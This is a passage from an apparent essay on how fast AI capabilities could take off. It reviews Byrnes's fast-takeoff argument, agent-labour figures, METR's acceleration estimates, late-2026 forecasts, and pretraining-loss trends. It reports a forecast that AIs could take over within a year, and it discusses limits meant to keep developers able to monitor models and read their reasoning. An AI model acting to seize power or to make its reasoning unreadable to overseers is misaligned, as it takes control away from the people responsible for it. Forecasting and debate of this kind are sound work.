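1. One design of human brain has learned to do everything from farming to building rockets, so a fairly simple and general way of learning must exist.
2. Language models don't have it. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, which helps them quickly but has a natural ceiling at what people already know.
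3. An AI that learned as the brain does would have to work its way up from nothing, so it would attract little attention until it could do things that language models can't.
4. By then it would have overcome nearly all the obstacles to superintelligence.
5. So the step from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent will be short.

Byrnes guesses that this step will take at most 30 person-years of research and two calendar years, and possibly no time at all, since a single training run might complete it. The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, has millions of person-years of research between similar points. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics chip might be enough to train a human-level AI of this kind. Recursive self-improvement could make the transition even faster, but he doesn't think a fast takeoff requires it.

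He compares this with AlphaZero, for which most of the work was reaching the level of a skilled player, and going far beyond it took little more. He also points to children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from and created their own sign language, whereas a language model trained without any grammatical text would not start to write grammatically.

In reply to Christiano, Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff needs an obstacle that lets a new kind of AI become impressive but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of an obstacle that would do this.

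People had brains much like ours for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, plausibly because culture took that long to accumulate. So a good general learner can take a very long time to get from its first abilities to science. An AI could shorten this by reading what people have written, and Byrnes imagines it mastering an unfamiliar subject in a day. It would still need experiments to learn what nobody has written down.

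Readers also objected that passing through the human range isn't always quick, since chess programs took about thirty years to get from beating amateurs to beating the world champion. They added that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would make the transition smoother. Byrnes answered that learning to predict the world helps any mind, but that adding imitation would probably hold the new kind of AI back.

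His claim about a ceiling now looks wrong. In 2025 he cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that might have stayed unsolved even if companies had spent billions on it, and he expected language models to remain ordinary research tools. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, and another Claude model found the argument that settled the invariant subspace problem. Models that began by imitating people have gone beyond what people knew, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check their work.

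Byrnes proposes a much broader test, in which an AI must found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Epoch's trials suggest that current models are much weaker at open-ended work like this than at proofs. The later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* shows that he still expects the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different. If he is right, we can infer little about how fast that generation will arrive from language models' familiarity with human culture.

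### How much of AI research still needs people

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much the agents work, and some of that work may be useless.

The record of human help is better evidence about bottlenecks. In OpenAI's data from the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

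*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures that OpenAI published in November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. A project that needs both kinds of work can go only as fast as the slower one allows.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks popular forecasts ignore this kind of evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with OpenAI's and Google's own figures from real work. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures, and those in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times longer. Naam says the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to use benchmark results to measure how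 much research AI can do alone. But AI can speed up research considerably without finishing long tasks alone, if people can correct it quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an internal index of benchmark scores. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), adds that METR spent 11 weeks on the study and that the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of estimating test difficulty give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

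METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It judged that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for that judgment. The 80% figure is therefore much less certain than the acceleration itself.

### Forecasts from November 2026

The METR study immediately affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, took it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. The calculation is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, where 0.9 is the extra speed and 0.8 is the share of it due to AI. By the bottleneck formula, an overall speedup of 1.7 means that at most 59% of the work can still be going at its old pace.

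In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the group member who expected the fastest progress had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

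They reached this conclusion by several methods, with central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods are not independent, because several extend recent trends at the same few companies, and the earliest date comes from a model that takes the 1.7 as given. Even with the most aggressive assumptions, that model had previously put the chance of such an acceleration by November at less than 4%. Either something unlikely happened or the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues are still looking for the mistake.

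Christiano has also changed his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. If AI started a one-year doubling of world output around then, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would be fast by the measure Christiano proposed in 2018.

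Others expect this to take longer. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil, one of the three critics who called stories of AI doom unfalsifiable, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. These forecasts differ mainly because the forecasters disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development, and much less because they disagree about whether it will be alien.

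### Faster imitation

Some of the newest evidence concerns pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress at prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI, and publishes OpenAI's figures for it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

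A model can quickly become much better at predicting what people write, so training that keeps AI close to human culture can also produce rapid gains. This doesn't fit well with Byrnes's idea that imitation leads to gradual progress. The model's prediction loss can't keep falling at this rate indefinitely, because it can't go below the entropy of the text.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. The gains from two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power would then have arrived all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up, and the curve should soon flatten. This should become clear after a few more models are released.

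According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers noted on 5 December that the loss breaks from its earlier trend while two broad indices of capability don't. They suggest this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on most of its measures sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. One measure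 showed no acceleration, possibly because it gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. Pretraining and reinforcement learning have therefore both produced rapid gains, although only pretraining rewards a model for writing as people do.

This matters for Pachocki's proposal to slow AI down. He suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that none of them cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar loss curve for the company. He agrees that people must oversee recursive self-improvement, but warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. Lorica explains that developers who couldn't lower the loss any further would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A rule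 meant to give people time to understand AI could then push developers towards the training that does least to keep AI's reasoning readable.
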